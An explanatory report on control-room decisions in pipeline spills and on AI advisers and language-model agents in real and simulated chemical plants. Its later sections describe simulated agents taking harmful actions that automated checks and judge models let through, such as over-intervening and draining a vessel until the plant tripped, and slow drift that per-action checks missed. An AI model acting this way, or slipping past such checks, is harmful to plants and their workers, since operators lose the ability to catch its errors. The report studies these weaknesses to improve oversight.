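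Looking at the pipe could have shown whether there was a leak. Enbridge's procedure called for field staff to check for one before a restart, but the control centre asked nobody near Marshall to do so. The regional manager argued that "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that". A resident had called the emergency number about a strong smell at 21:25 the evening before, and further calls followed. Firefighters had searched with a gas detector that was unlikely to register crude oil except at close range, and Enbridge did not hear about the calls. Its control room staff took the lack of reports as evidence that there was no leak, much as people in the automation experiments took the lack of a warning from an aid as evidence that nothing was wrong. In San Pedro Bay, a ship's crew reported an oil slick to the Coast Guard at 18:30 and satellite analysts noticed a possible slick at 18:58,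 but nobody told Beta.

### How false alarms weaken true ones

Enbridge's analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift about leak alarms in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. If only a handful of these concerned real leaks, an analyst who always attributed the alarm to column separation or instruments would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, similarly estimated in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline—Twice* that 99 out of 100 such alarms are false.

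Even if only one alarm in 100 signals a rupture, further evidence can quickly make a rupture much more likely. Suppose that after nearly an hour of pumping, most of the oil has not arrived and the pressure has not recovered. With invented figures, say this happens in 90 per cent of ruptures and 2 per cent of false alarms. Of 10,000 alarms, 100 would be ruptures, 90 of them with these signs, and 9,900 would be false alarms, 198 of them with these signs. The chance of a rupture is then 90 / 288, or about 31 per cent, which is far too high to keep pumping.

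The Marshall team had this evidence by 05:00 but never combined it in this way. Software could do so, and an American Petroleum Institute guide quoted by the NTSB already described it as desirable for a program to give the probable cause of a leak alarm. An AI could do this if it used the pressures, volumes and elevation. An AI trained mainly on Enbridge's past alarms would have seen a great many that staff had labelled column separation and hardly any ruptures, so it might well have given the same answer as the analysts.

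Controllers can also doubt signs of a leak on pipelines without a leak alarm. In November 2023, a third pipeline leaked about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil into the Gulf off Louisiana. NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* reports that the control system's data indicated a leak for more than 11 hours, but the system did not alert the controller. The controller was unsure whether the data were accurate and did not shut the line down.

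### Advice from someone outside the chain of command

The Marshall analysts worked for the information technology department and had no authority over the pipeline. Their job was to judge whether the leak software was working. Under their own flowchart, when the software showed vapour in the line, they were to report that it was unreliable and leave the decision to restart to the operator. Under the control room's procedures, which a different group had written, they were expected to call each alarm "valid" or "false".

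Those two answers mean different things. If the software cannot tell whether there is a leak, its alarm proves little either way and staff have to rely on other evidence, whereas a false alarm means there is no leak. When the analyst called the alarm false because the software could not tell, the supervisor took the missing evidence as a sign that there was no leak. The label also mattered because staff could resume without approval after a false alarm but needed permission from a supervisor or regional manager after a valid one.

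The NTSB concluded that the second analyst had in practice become the team's leader, because he offered both a cause and a remedy. The operator voiced his doubts but carried on, although he had full authority to stop the line and the company had promised no repercussions for doing so. The shift leads had been appointed mainly as managers of people, and the supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst.

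An AI aid could easily end up in the analyst's position. It has no formal authority, it may be the only participant that appears to understand the model, and it always produces an answer. A screen that shows no alarm when the model is uncertain repeats the analyst's mistake. A safer screen would show that the model is outside its working range, along with the readings that are still valid, such as zero pressure at Marshall.

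### Rules that did not stop the pumps

Both companies had written rules that called for a shutdown. Enbridge adopted its rule after a 1991 spill at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, where its staff also blamed column separation and instrument error and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. About 1.7 million gallons escaped. The rule required staff to stop a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

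A wrong explanation satisfies that rule as well as a right one. At Marshall the analyst had an explanation in two minutes, and an AI that can explain any reading would have one in seconds. Another Enbridge rule required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls after three or more signs of a leak, regardless of any explanation. The first shift had three signs by 18:03, but several of the alarms cleared and the staff never counted them. One operator told investigators that colleagues had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit.

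Beta's procedure was stricter and gave the order to shut down in bold red letters. Its staff stopped the pump eight times but did not close the valves that isolate the pipe, and nothing prevented them from starting the pump again. Beta's pumps would stop automatically at abnormally low pressure, but a volume imbalance only set off an alarm.

At Enbridge's rate of calls, an automatic shutdown after every leak alarm could stop lines several times a day, and each stop and restart can cause column separation and more alarms. A narrower rule could prevent a restart after a leak alarm until someone has inspected the pipe visually or ruled out a leak with a second, independent measurement. Line 6B had already been idle for ten hours, so a few more hours for such a check would have cost little compared with the spill.

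### What regulators and companies changed

US rules for pipeline control rooms are older than the Marshall spill. In 2005 the NTSB reviewed 13 accidents on liquid pipelines and found that control-room staff were slow to recognise the leak in ten of them. Congress passed a law in 2006, and PHMSA issued its control room rule in December 2009. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) requires companies to train controllers, define their roles, prevent fatigue, manage alarms and review whether control-room actions contributed to an accident. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Control Room Management Regulations Require Structured Management Approach* (2010) adds that operators of liquid pipelines must document shift changes and check alarm settings whenever they calibrate or change the instruments.

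Some of these duties address what went wrong at Marshall, particularly the unwritten handover. But companies were given time to comply, with a deadline of February 2012 for putting the fatigue measures into practice. By 2021 the rule was fully in force, and PHMSA found that Beta had not followed it. Beta's controllers had no formal training on the leak-detection system, and the company could not show that it had rehearsed an emergency shutdown in the previous five years. eCFR's *Control room management* shows that the rule remains in the federal code. The code now also has sections on notification of a potential rupture and on shut-off valves for ruptures on land, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints it.

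After Marshall, the NTSB recommended that PHMSA require team training for control-room staff, similar to airline crews' training, and extend its qualification tests to everyone who takes part in operating decisions. Only the operators had had to requalify. The NTSB also asked Enbridge to train whole teams twice a year with the leak software included, because the existing simulators had no leak-software alarms. Enbridge added technical specialists, required written handovers, and forbade staff to override approved procedures. It also told analysts to say only whether an alarm was valid. This rule stops analysts from proposing a restart, but they still give the one-word verdict that had misled the supervisor.

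The recommendations after San Pedro Bay dealt mostly with ships and anchorages, but Beta agreed to revise its shutdown procedures and train staff on them in simulations. After the 2023 spill, Third Coast, the pipeline's owner, added a leak alarm. The alarm should help a controller who is unsure of the data, although the first two accidents show that staff may not believe it.

### Hindsight and selection

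Readers of these reports know from the first page that the pipe was broken, so zero pressure at Marshall looks like proof, while the closed pumping station and the drained terminal look like excuses. The staff saw all of these at once, along with three other pipelines on the same operator's console. The NTSB allows for this when it calls their assumption of column separation "natural".

One way to correct for hindsight is to look at what people said before they knew the outcome. The Marshall operator said during the first restart that there might be a leak, the Sarnia operator objected to the second restart, and the next shift's operator found the pressure drop in the records. The evidence was therefore strong enough for people on duty to doubt the explanation, and the failure was largely in how the team handled those doubts. In California, the hand measurement showed missing oil several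 hours before the final shutdown.

Selection bias is harder to correct for. When an operator stops a line within minutes and a crew repairs a small leak, there is little to investigate. The ten slow responses among 13 accidents therefore do not mean that operators miss three leaks in four. Suppose, hypothetically, that operators respond promptly to 90 of 100 leaks. If investigators examine all ten slow cases but only three prompt ones, they will also find delays in ten of 13 accidents, although operators were slow to respond to only one leak in ten.

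Accident reports also leave out the alarms that staff correctly dismissed, so they cannot be used to estimate how much lost production and how many needless restarts the staff's judgement prevented. They describe step by step, in the participants' own words, how a failure can unfold, but they don't provide a probability for crediting the operator's response in a risk calculation. Features that recur across accidents are still informative, since Enbridge staff made the same misreading in 1991 and 2010.

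These limits matter even more for AI advice. None of the spills involved an AI adviser. The accident at the Nanjing air-separation plant comes closer, but the controller there acted directly on the plant and did not advise anyone. A count of published accidents that investigators attribute to AI advice would be a poor measure of how often such advice does harm. It would miss errors that operators caught and those that a safety system stopped with a shutdown. Investigators could also miss the AI's part in an accident. At Marshall they could follow the analyst's reasoning because he explained it to colleagues over the telephone and later in interviews. On-screen advice that later changes leaves no such record unless the plant stores what the operator saw and when.

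## AI recommenders in working plants

Most public information about AI advisers in real facilities comes from the companies that sell or have installed them. These companies usually describe what the system does and what it saved, but say much less about how operators used it. Google's data centres are a useful first example because people there carried out the AI's advice by hand before the company let the AI act directly.

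### Google's data centres

Data centres remove heat from their servers with pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which a control system adjusts much as it would in a process plant. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system to recommend settings for this equipment. The team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the building's energy use. They used other networks to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended actions would not break operating limits.

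Google's AI for data centre cooling initially only made recommendations, and data centre managers decided whether to carry them out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Evans and Gao report that cooling used 40 per cent less energy in tests at a live data centre, but they do not report how many recommendations the managers accepted.

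By 2018 Google had moved several data centres to closed-loop mode. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, trace the idea for this to the operators. Operators had learned some better practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system reads the sensors and chooses actions every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each set of changes, the work would take nearly ten hours a day. A late response to this kind of advice mostly wastes energy, so the case for removing the human step was based on workload rather than danger.

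Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards actions whose effects it cannot confidently predict, and checks the rest against limits that the operators have set. The local control system then checks the actions again before applying them. Google also monitors the AI for broken limits and keeps the cloud software in constant contact with the site. If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state, and does so smoothly to avoid a sudden disturbance. Ordinary rule-based automation can take over the cooling. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

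Only one of the eight, the operators' override, needs a person to act in time. The AI hands over to automation that can already run the plant. At Nanjing, by contrast, the operators had to recover by hand after the controller was switched off, and they were too slow.

Savings under direct AI control grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google deliberately held the direct system to a narrower operating range, and the earlier 40 per cent figure comes from a different test, so the gap does not show that people carrying out the AI's advice did better. Gamble and Gao do not report how often or why operators left AI control.

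### A controlled trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of this approach. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a building-management company, on the cooling plants of a university and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the AI scored a large set of possible settings, discarded those it expected to break a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The building's own control system could alter the choice before passing it to the equipment. The paper calls these outputs "recommendations", but the trials ran in closed-loop mode, without a person approving each one.

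The researchers alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller for three months. They left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Energy use was 9 per cent lower under the AI at one site and 13 per cent lower at the other. They published figures on how often the plant's readings stayed within limits for only one trial, and there the AI did about as well as the rule-based controller. The trials are much better evidence than a comparison with past performance, but they tested the AI against another automatic controller, not an operator.

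*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also reports that when the AI had no safe action available, it returned control to the ordinary controller.

The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings. Some of the facility managers' limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable one in advance. The operator's power to take over is therefore most valuable for problems that nobody wrote down, because automatic checks will also miss them.

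Luo and colleagues found another flaw that ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal. Trane's controller had kept many settings constant throughout the historical data. A model trained on these data could predict energy use well without using the settings, which made it useless for choosing between them. The researchers had to test separately whether its predictions changed sensibly when a setting changed. A chemical plant's logs could cause the same flaw. If operators have always responded to falling pressure in the methanol tank with a nitrogen flow of 5 cubic metres per hour, a model cannot learn from the logs what a flow of 7 would do.

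### Steam warnings at a Texas refinery

Process plants have mostly started by using AI for warnings. Honeywell (2026), a large supplier of control systems, launched its Experion Operations Assistant in March after pilots with partners that included the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. The product works in advisory mode, combining past and live plant data and using language models to warn of approaching problems. A Honeywell brochure shows a timeline of scheduled activities and possible anomalies, and a panel that gathers the relevant readings when an alarm sounds. Honeywell says that in the pilots the predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded.

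TotalEnergies tried the product at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy residual oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The unit depends on a steam-driven compressor. When the steam pressure dips, the compressor can trip, which shuts down the plant and sends gas to the flare. Operators can prevent this by cutting off less important steam users, but they often had too little time to choose which ones.

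The trade magazine Control covered talks by two of the company's engineers. *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports Frederic Robert's account of five pressure dips that the assistant predicted, on average 12 minutes ahead. Operators used the time to shed load and keep the compressor running. In *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), published seven months later, Thomas Klein said that the predictions came 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before and that operators had acted on "at least two" alerts since the refinery installed the model.

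Klein's "at least two" is the only count of operators' actions in these accounts. It does not give an acceptance rate, because he did not say how many alerts the operators had received. Dividing two by Robert's five would be wrong, since the counts may cover different periods and two is a minimum.

Five correct predictions are also a small sample. Even if the model had missed no dips, five out of five would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it catches more than 55 per cent of them. Robert's figures, as Control reports them, do not include any dips the model missed.

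Published warning times differ. Klein put the average gain at about 18 minutes, the top of his own range. Ford (2026), writing for Honeywell in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, says the assistant at Port Arthur predicted potential alarm incidents up to 10 minutes ahead. The difference may come partly from improvements to the model and partly from measuring against different starting points. Klein also said that accuracy "increased by 85%", which could mean that it reached 85 per cent or rose by 85 per cent of its earlier value.

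Klein said the refinery dropped a model that predicted the levels in the coke drums, which operators have to switch as they fill. The model reached 75 per cent accuracy, but the decision to switch also depends on conditions it did not cover. Klein sees strong potential in another model, also about 75 per cent accurate, that predicts when the heater tubes will need cleaning. The tubes need cleaning about once a month and the model updates every two hours, so planners can wait for several more predictions before they commit, while operators deciding whether to switch a drum have less time to wait.

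The refinery also installed guidance for more than 300 measurement points on the coker. The guidance shows operators what happened in earlier alarms and which response worked best. Specialists at TotalEnergies checked it first, and Klein said it was most valuable to new operators. Because it draws on past responses, it may suggest little that the plant has not already tried, just as the cooling model could not learn from settings that never changed.

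Chevron uses alarm guidance too. Control's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) includes Honeywell's statement that it improved response times there, but no times.

### What five minutes of warning is worth

The value of a warning depends on how long the operator needs and how fast the plant reacts. The table applies the lognormal model from the timing section to invented figures, with σ = 0.8. The calculation subtracts the process delay from the available time, adds five minutes for the warning, and assumes that the operator starts work as soon as the warning appears.

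| Case | Alarm to consequence | Process delay | Median response | P(late), alarm only | P(late), with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor about to trip | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 3 min | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Temperature rising quickly | 5 min | 1 min | 3 min | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Large tank filling slowly | 60 min | 10 min | 5 min | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Plant slow to respond | 5 min | 15 min | 3 min | 1.00 | 1.00 |

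The compressor case resembles the steam dips at Port Arthur in that nobody can respond in time to the alarm alone, so an earlier warning gives operators a chance to act. The large tank already allows enough time, so an extra warning mostly gives the operator more to read. If a corrective action takes 15 minutes to work, five minutes of notice does not help. These differences exist even within one plant. In the commercial cooling systems, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but the order in which the chillers started could change only every few weeks.

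An average warning time can hide warnings that come too late to act on. If five warnings came 4, 6, 12, 18 and 20 minutes ahead, the average would be 12 minutes, but two would be too late if shedding steam load takes eight minutes. Robert said that the refinery would like 15 to 25 minutes of warning, and that adding outside information such as the weather could improve the predictions.

Earlier warnings are harder to check. Fifteen minutes before a dip, the steam pressure may still look normal. An operator who compares the warning with other readings, as the training advice recommends, may find nothing to support it and wait. The students in the AutoCAMS simulator had an easier task because the readings they needed to test a diagnosis were already available.

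Whether the operator should act on a warning without confirming it depends on what the action costs. Honeywell puts the cost of an unplanned outage at more than $2 million. If shedding steam users cost $20,000 and always prevented a $2 million outage, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of a real dip exceeded 1 per cent, even if most warnings were false. If the only effective action were a controlled shutdown that cost $1 million, the warning would have to be right at least half the time.

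### Closed-loop trials at Borouge

In January 2026, the petrochemical company Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept with Honeywell for AI-powered autonomous operations at Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The trials took place in live production. Middle East AI News' *Borouge completes AI autonomous operations proof of concept* places them at the Borouge 2 cracker, a unit that breaks hydrocarbons into the raw materials for plastics. Ford describes an AI agent that identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight", and presents the pilot as a move from informing an operator to closed-loop control.

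Honeywell (2026) introduced its Experion Cognition platform in June. It includes one agent that looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted without setting off an alarm, one that looks for unusual patterns across the process, and one that follows fixed rules. Colin Hams of Honeywell told the company's user conference that the system can automatically replace a drifting sensor's value with a calculated one. He also said the plant's experts check every response beforehand, so the AI does not invent one during an upset.

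Replacing a bad reading could have helped at Nanjing, where a miscalibrated measurement misled the controller. But the replacement also changes the controller's input and may change what the operator sees. If the methanol tank's pressure really were falling and the agent wrongly substituted a normal value, the effect would be the same as that of a stuck sensor. A separate low-pressure alarm would help only if the agent could not also replace the reading that triggers it. Experts can approve the response to a faulty sensor in advance, but they cannot confirm then that the agent will correctly identify which sensor is faulty.

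In Control's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), Honeywell's user experience director, Graeme Laycock, also describes the same product in approval mode, in which users can pause the system, review what it proposes, and allow or refuse it. Borouge did not specify in its announcement which actions at Ruwais needed approval, so "minimal operator oversight" could mean a few approvals or none.

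In approval mode, another Honeywell tool lets the operator edit a recommendation as well as accept or refuse it. Control (2026) describes an assistant for predictive controllers that explains their moves and, when a limit restricts a controller, ranks five possible corrections. If it suggests raising the limit on reflux, the liquid returned to a distillation column, to 250, the operator can enter 240 and then accept. The new limit goes straight to the controller. A record of these edits would show how far operators disagree with the advice, unlike a count of acceptances, but the article does not include one.

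Borouge gives its results as potential gains: up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs. The downtime figure would be especially hard to measure in a short trial. If a unit stops unexpectedly four times a year, chance alone typically changes the yearly count by about two in either direction, while a 20 per cent improvement would lower it by less than one. The announcement does not give the length of the trial, the number of abnormal situations, or how often operators stepped in. *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), published by the Emirati news agency WAM in November, still described the work as a completed proof of concept with the same potential gains.

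Honeywell expects the platform to let each operator take on more responsibility and to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge close to a veteran's. Both would make a failure harder to handle. An operator who covers two units has more to catch up on when the AI reaches its limits, and an inexperienced one is less likely to notice that it has. The gains from fewer staff would appear on every shift but the harm only in a rare upset, so a short trial would make the change look beneficial.

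Borouge is also working with the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. Borouge (2025) announced that Yokogawa would use AI at Ruwais to predict anomalies, allow faster correction, and explore autonomous control-room operations. Middle East AI News reports that the project is at the Borouge 3 cracker. The trial had not yet produced results when Borouge made the announcement.

### What companies do not publish

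All the evidence from process plants in this section comes from companies that sell these products or have invested in them. On its *Honeywell Users Group* page, Control marks its June 2026 conference articles, including the one on Klein's talk, as sponsored. The companies choose which figures to release, and few of those figures concern the operator. The figures could still be accurate, and Klein did report a model that the refinery dropped.

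| Deployment | Mode | What people do | Published count of accepted or overridden advice | Comparison behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Advisory | Decide on recommendations and carry them out | None | AI advice on and off |
| Google, 2018 | Closed-loop | Set limits, supervise, take over if needed | None | Past performance |
| Commercial buildings | Closed-loop | Set limits | None | Rule-based controller on alternate days |
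| TotalEnergies steam warnings | Advisory | Shed steam users | "At least two" alerts acted on | None given |
| Borouge with Honeywell | Closed-loop | "Minimal operator oversight" | None | None given |

The most important missing figure is the number of false warnings. An average warning time covers only predictions that preceded a real event, so it could be 12 minutes for a model with one false warning per real dip and for a model with fifty. Operators would soon treat those two models very differently.

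False warnings are hard to count once operators act on them. If operators shed load and no dip follows, either the action worked or no dip was coming. Honeywell's figure of 5 to 10 minutes has this problem wherever operators prevented the alarm. A plant can avoid it by running the model for some months without showing operators its warnings, then comparing the recorded warnings with the alarms that followed. The comparison would show how many dips the model missed, how many warnings were false, and how the warning times were distributed. The plant could then test whether the warnings improve the outcome by showing them only in some periods, as the cooling researchers did with control. This test would not measure how much operators' own skill had declined while they had the aid.

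Companies also rarely publish how many warnings operators ignored. Ignoring a warning is sometimes the right decision, so the count is hard to interpret without knowing whether the predicted event happened and whether the operator saw the warning.

How much of a warning's notice operators use depends on how soon they act. If the warning comes 12 minutes ahead and the operator waits 10 minutes for the pressure to start falling, the gain is two minutes. A pilot study could record when the warning appeared, when the operator opened a related display, and when the first relevant valve moved. Chevron's improved response times may come from records like these, but an engineer would need to see the times before and after to judge them.

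Vendors may have good reasons to keep these records private, because the records describe a customer's process upsets and its staff's decisions. A company considering one of these products can require such records as a condition of its own pilot.

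## Simulated plants with an AI in the operator's place

Companies publish little about how operators use AI advice, so it is hard to tell whether operators catch the AI's mistakes or mostly delay actions that would have worked. In 2026, several researchers let an AI run a simulated plant in closed-loop mode without an operator. Their tests show what an AI can do alone, but none included a human operator handling the same faults.

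### An AI in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which control engineers have compared methods since the 1990s. The plant is unstable without constant control and shuts down automatically if, for example, the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals.

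Alhazmi, who works for the petrochemical company SABIC, ran 13 scenarios three times each with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours. The ordinary controllers are sufficient in five scenarios. In another five, the emergencies, they let the pressure rise until the plant trips. The remaining three require a change of product grade that the ordinary controllers cannot achieve.

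The AI was Claude Sonnet 5, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It had no special training for the plant. Software called it when a new alarm sounded, at most once every 15 minutes, and otherwise every two hours. Each time, the model received a summary of the plant that included the distance to every limit and the time left at the current rate of change. It returned a diagnosis and one action from a fixed list:

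- change one of nine setpoints within set limits
- switch on one of two protective components that the plant already had
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a staged 25 per cent production cut
- do nothing
- shut the plant down in an orderly way, which counted as a failure

The AI could not move a valve directly. The software checked each proposal against fixed limits on its size and frequency. For setpoint changes and protective components, it also simulated the plant's next six hours with and without the action. The software refused an action if it would trip the plant when doing nothing would not, trip it more than six minutes sooner than doing nothing, or use up too much of the pressure or temperature margin. After a refusal, the AI could revise its proposal once.

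An accepted action took effect 0.05 hours (three minutes) after the call. Alhazmi chose this delay, and the time the AI provider's computers actually took did not affect the simulated plant.

With the AI in charge, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes. Under basic control (the ordinary controllers alone), it did so in 24 and tripped in all 15 emergencies.

Speed had little effect on this result. In one emergency the pressure alarm sounded 2.9 hours into the run, and under basic control the plant tripped at about six hours. The assumed delay was less than 2 per cent of the time between the alarm and the trip. An operator who took half an hour to decide would still have acted two and a half hours before the trip, although the plant needs some of that time to respond.

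### How much of the result came from the AI

A conventional controller with both protective components switched on also kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. One component holds the proportions of the feed steady, and the other cuts production as the plant nears a limit. Basic control had both switched off, so much of the gain came from turning on components that engineers had already designed for such upsets.

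Choosing when to turn it on did not require a language model either. Alhazmi wrote a fixed table of rules, such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical and switching on the protective components when alarms persist. Given the same summary as the AI, the table kept the plant within its limits as often as the AI did.

The AI identified the right fault in all 15 emergencies, compared with two for the rule table. However, an episode counted as correct if any of the model's answers during it were right, and its final diagnoses were less accurate. A correct diagnosis matters to the people who repair the plant, even when it does not change the outcome of the episode.

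The checks made no difference to the score. Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes without the forward simulation and then without any checks, and the plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original runs, the simulation had blocked no actions and the fixed limits had blocked three, all of which proved harmless when allowed. Alhazmi regards the checks as an independent protection layer on which the performance does not depend. However, the runs provide no evidence of how often the checks would stop a harmful action, because they never stopped one.

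The same checks did let harmful actions through when Alhazmi ran cheaper configurations, which used GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or Sonnet 5 with less reasoning. The plant tripped three times across all 156 episodes.

- Sonnet 5 with less reasoning blamed a sticking valve for a change in the feed, and a vessel overfilled.
- GLM-5.2 diagnosed a fault correctly, then changed its mind and corrected for a problem that did not exist.
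- GLM-5.2 also intervened in a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and drained a vessel until the plant tripped.

Each action in these episodes was allowed by itself, but together they caused harm that built up over hours. Checking one action at a time is poorly suited to catching this kind of failure. An operator watching the trends might have noticed it in that time.

Across the four configurations, the AI intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes in which the right response was to do nothing. Only one of those interventions tripped the plant, but harmless disturbances are far more frequent than emergencies in a real plant. If a plant had one a week, a rate of one trip in 60 would mean an AI-caused shutdown about every 14 months. Sonnet 5 with full reasoning caused no trips in its 15 such episodes, but that is too few to show that its rate is lower.

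There were also only 15 emergency episodes. Success in all of them shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below 18 per cent, which is not enough to justify the tenfold risk reduction that safety rules credit to an operator. Even the 18 per cent limit is optimistic, because the 15 episodes are five scenarios repeated with different measurement noise.

### Twenty faults and five kinds of check

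In OperAItor, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight controllers, 22 alarms, standby pumps and 11 independent interlocks. The 20 scenarios contain one to three faults each, and 18 of them stopped the plant when no agent intervened.

The agent first detects abnormal operation and ranks the likely causes. It then looks up the affected equipment in a database of plant knowledge, and a language model proposes up to three commands. The commands can change setpoints, reduce the feed, start a standby pump or request emergency cooling, but cannot override an interlock.

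Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of handling the commands. With no check, the software carried out any correctly formed command. With a judge, a second call to the same language model reviewed each proposed command. The simulation check simulated the next 30 minutes. The rule check required the agent to cite real plant data, name the hazard, and show that it had permission and had followed the procedure. The fifth method combined the rule check with a simulation.

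The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped. The agent made one decision per event, except in the first row, where GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted.

| Model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
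| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Total out of 100 | 43 | 46 | 38 | 32 | 36 |

With one decision per event, checked agents on the three larger models cut stops from 18 to between five and eight. The same models had only seven stops without checks, so most of the gain came from having an agent. Checks mattered more when the agent kept intervening and when the model was weak.

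The judge was the least useful check. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the plant stopped in 15 scenarios with a judge and 13 without one. The judge approved some proposals that led to trips and rejected others that might have helped. It had the same kind of information as the model it was reviewing and may well have made the same mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of two scenarios could be chance, but across all five rows there was no sign that the judge helped.

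The rules helped the smallest model most, reducing its stops from 13 to seven. This may be because the rule check's form and the feedback on it prompted the model to act, rather than because the rules blocked bad commands. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the model did nothing without the check, but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes when it had to fill in the form. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this prompting from the effect of the check.

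The simulation check was valuable when an action looked sensible for one vessel but harmed the process as a whole. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column leaked. An unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. With the simulation check, the agent reduced the feed and kept the plant running until the leak ended. A larger model did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a side test, GPT-5 mini also kept proposing to return more liquid to the column while the drum was emptying.

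In the four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, the plant stopped nine to 13 minutes after the first fault, and no single action led to recovery. A combination of actions might have saved it. If not, the most useful thing an adviser, human or AI, could do is recommend an orderly shutdown early, but a benchmark that counts every stop as a failure would score that as a failure too.

### What automatic checks block and what they miss

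*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) examined a single check in more detail. A language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change took effect, software simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked the change if the column would cross any of nine limits.

The check missed the start of a slow drift. After a 20 per cent rise in the feed, the model sometimes treated the changed purity as the new target and moved its setpoint to match, then did so again as the purity fell further. This happened in six of ten runs at one operating point. The check allowed each step because it looked stable for the next 30 minutes. When the drift became large enough to block, the software kept the last accepted target, which had already drifted. The check greatly reduced the worst errors, but none of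 the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to the original target within the hour. Adding one line to the model's instructions, without any check, eliminated the drift in all ten runs.

The check also blocked good settings. Of its 590 interventions, 534 occurred because the target purity of 99 per cent was also one of the limits. The ordinary controller overshot the target by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the software counted that as a violation. At another operating point the check rejected the first setting in all 50 runs, so none could start. Even so, 318 interventions replaced a harmful proposal with the correct target.

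If a plant used a check like Rosenthal's to screen recommendations for operators, the operators might learn to override it, as they learn to ignore false alarms. Setting the target slightly inside the limit would remove most of the false blocks.

Rosenthal also compared the unchecked AI with a model predictive controller. When the column had to hold its targets against disturbances, the AI's error was about ten times the controller's. When the column had to reach its targets from an unfamiliar operating point, the AI's error was about a third of the controller's, but roughly half of the AI's runs on that task failed. The results favour using conventional control for routine operation and a language model, if at all, only for unusual changes.

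### The AI's own computing delay

An AI that replaces the operator also takes time to respond. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), if the AI takes time τ to compute each output, an output that arrives at time t is based on plant data from t − τ, and the next output cannot arrive before t + τ.

In the compressor from the alarm example, the gas temperature rises by 8°C a minute, and the design limit is 40°C above the alarm setting. If the AI takes 118 seconds to answer, the gas is by then 16°C hotter than it was in the data. If the AI takes 405 seconds, the gas is 54°C hotter and has already passed the design limit.

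OperAItor took between 8 and 405 seconds per decision on average, depending on the model and the check. The longer time exceeds the roughly four and a half minutes that students without an aid took to make their first move in the formaldehyde simulator. These delays did not affect the plant-stop figures, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the AI was deciding.

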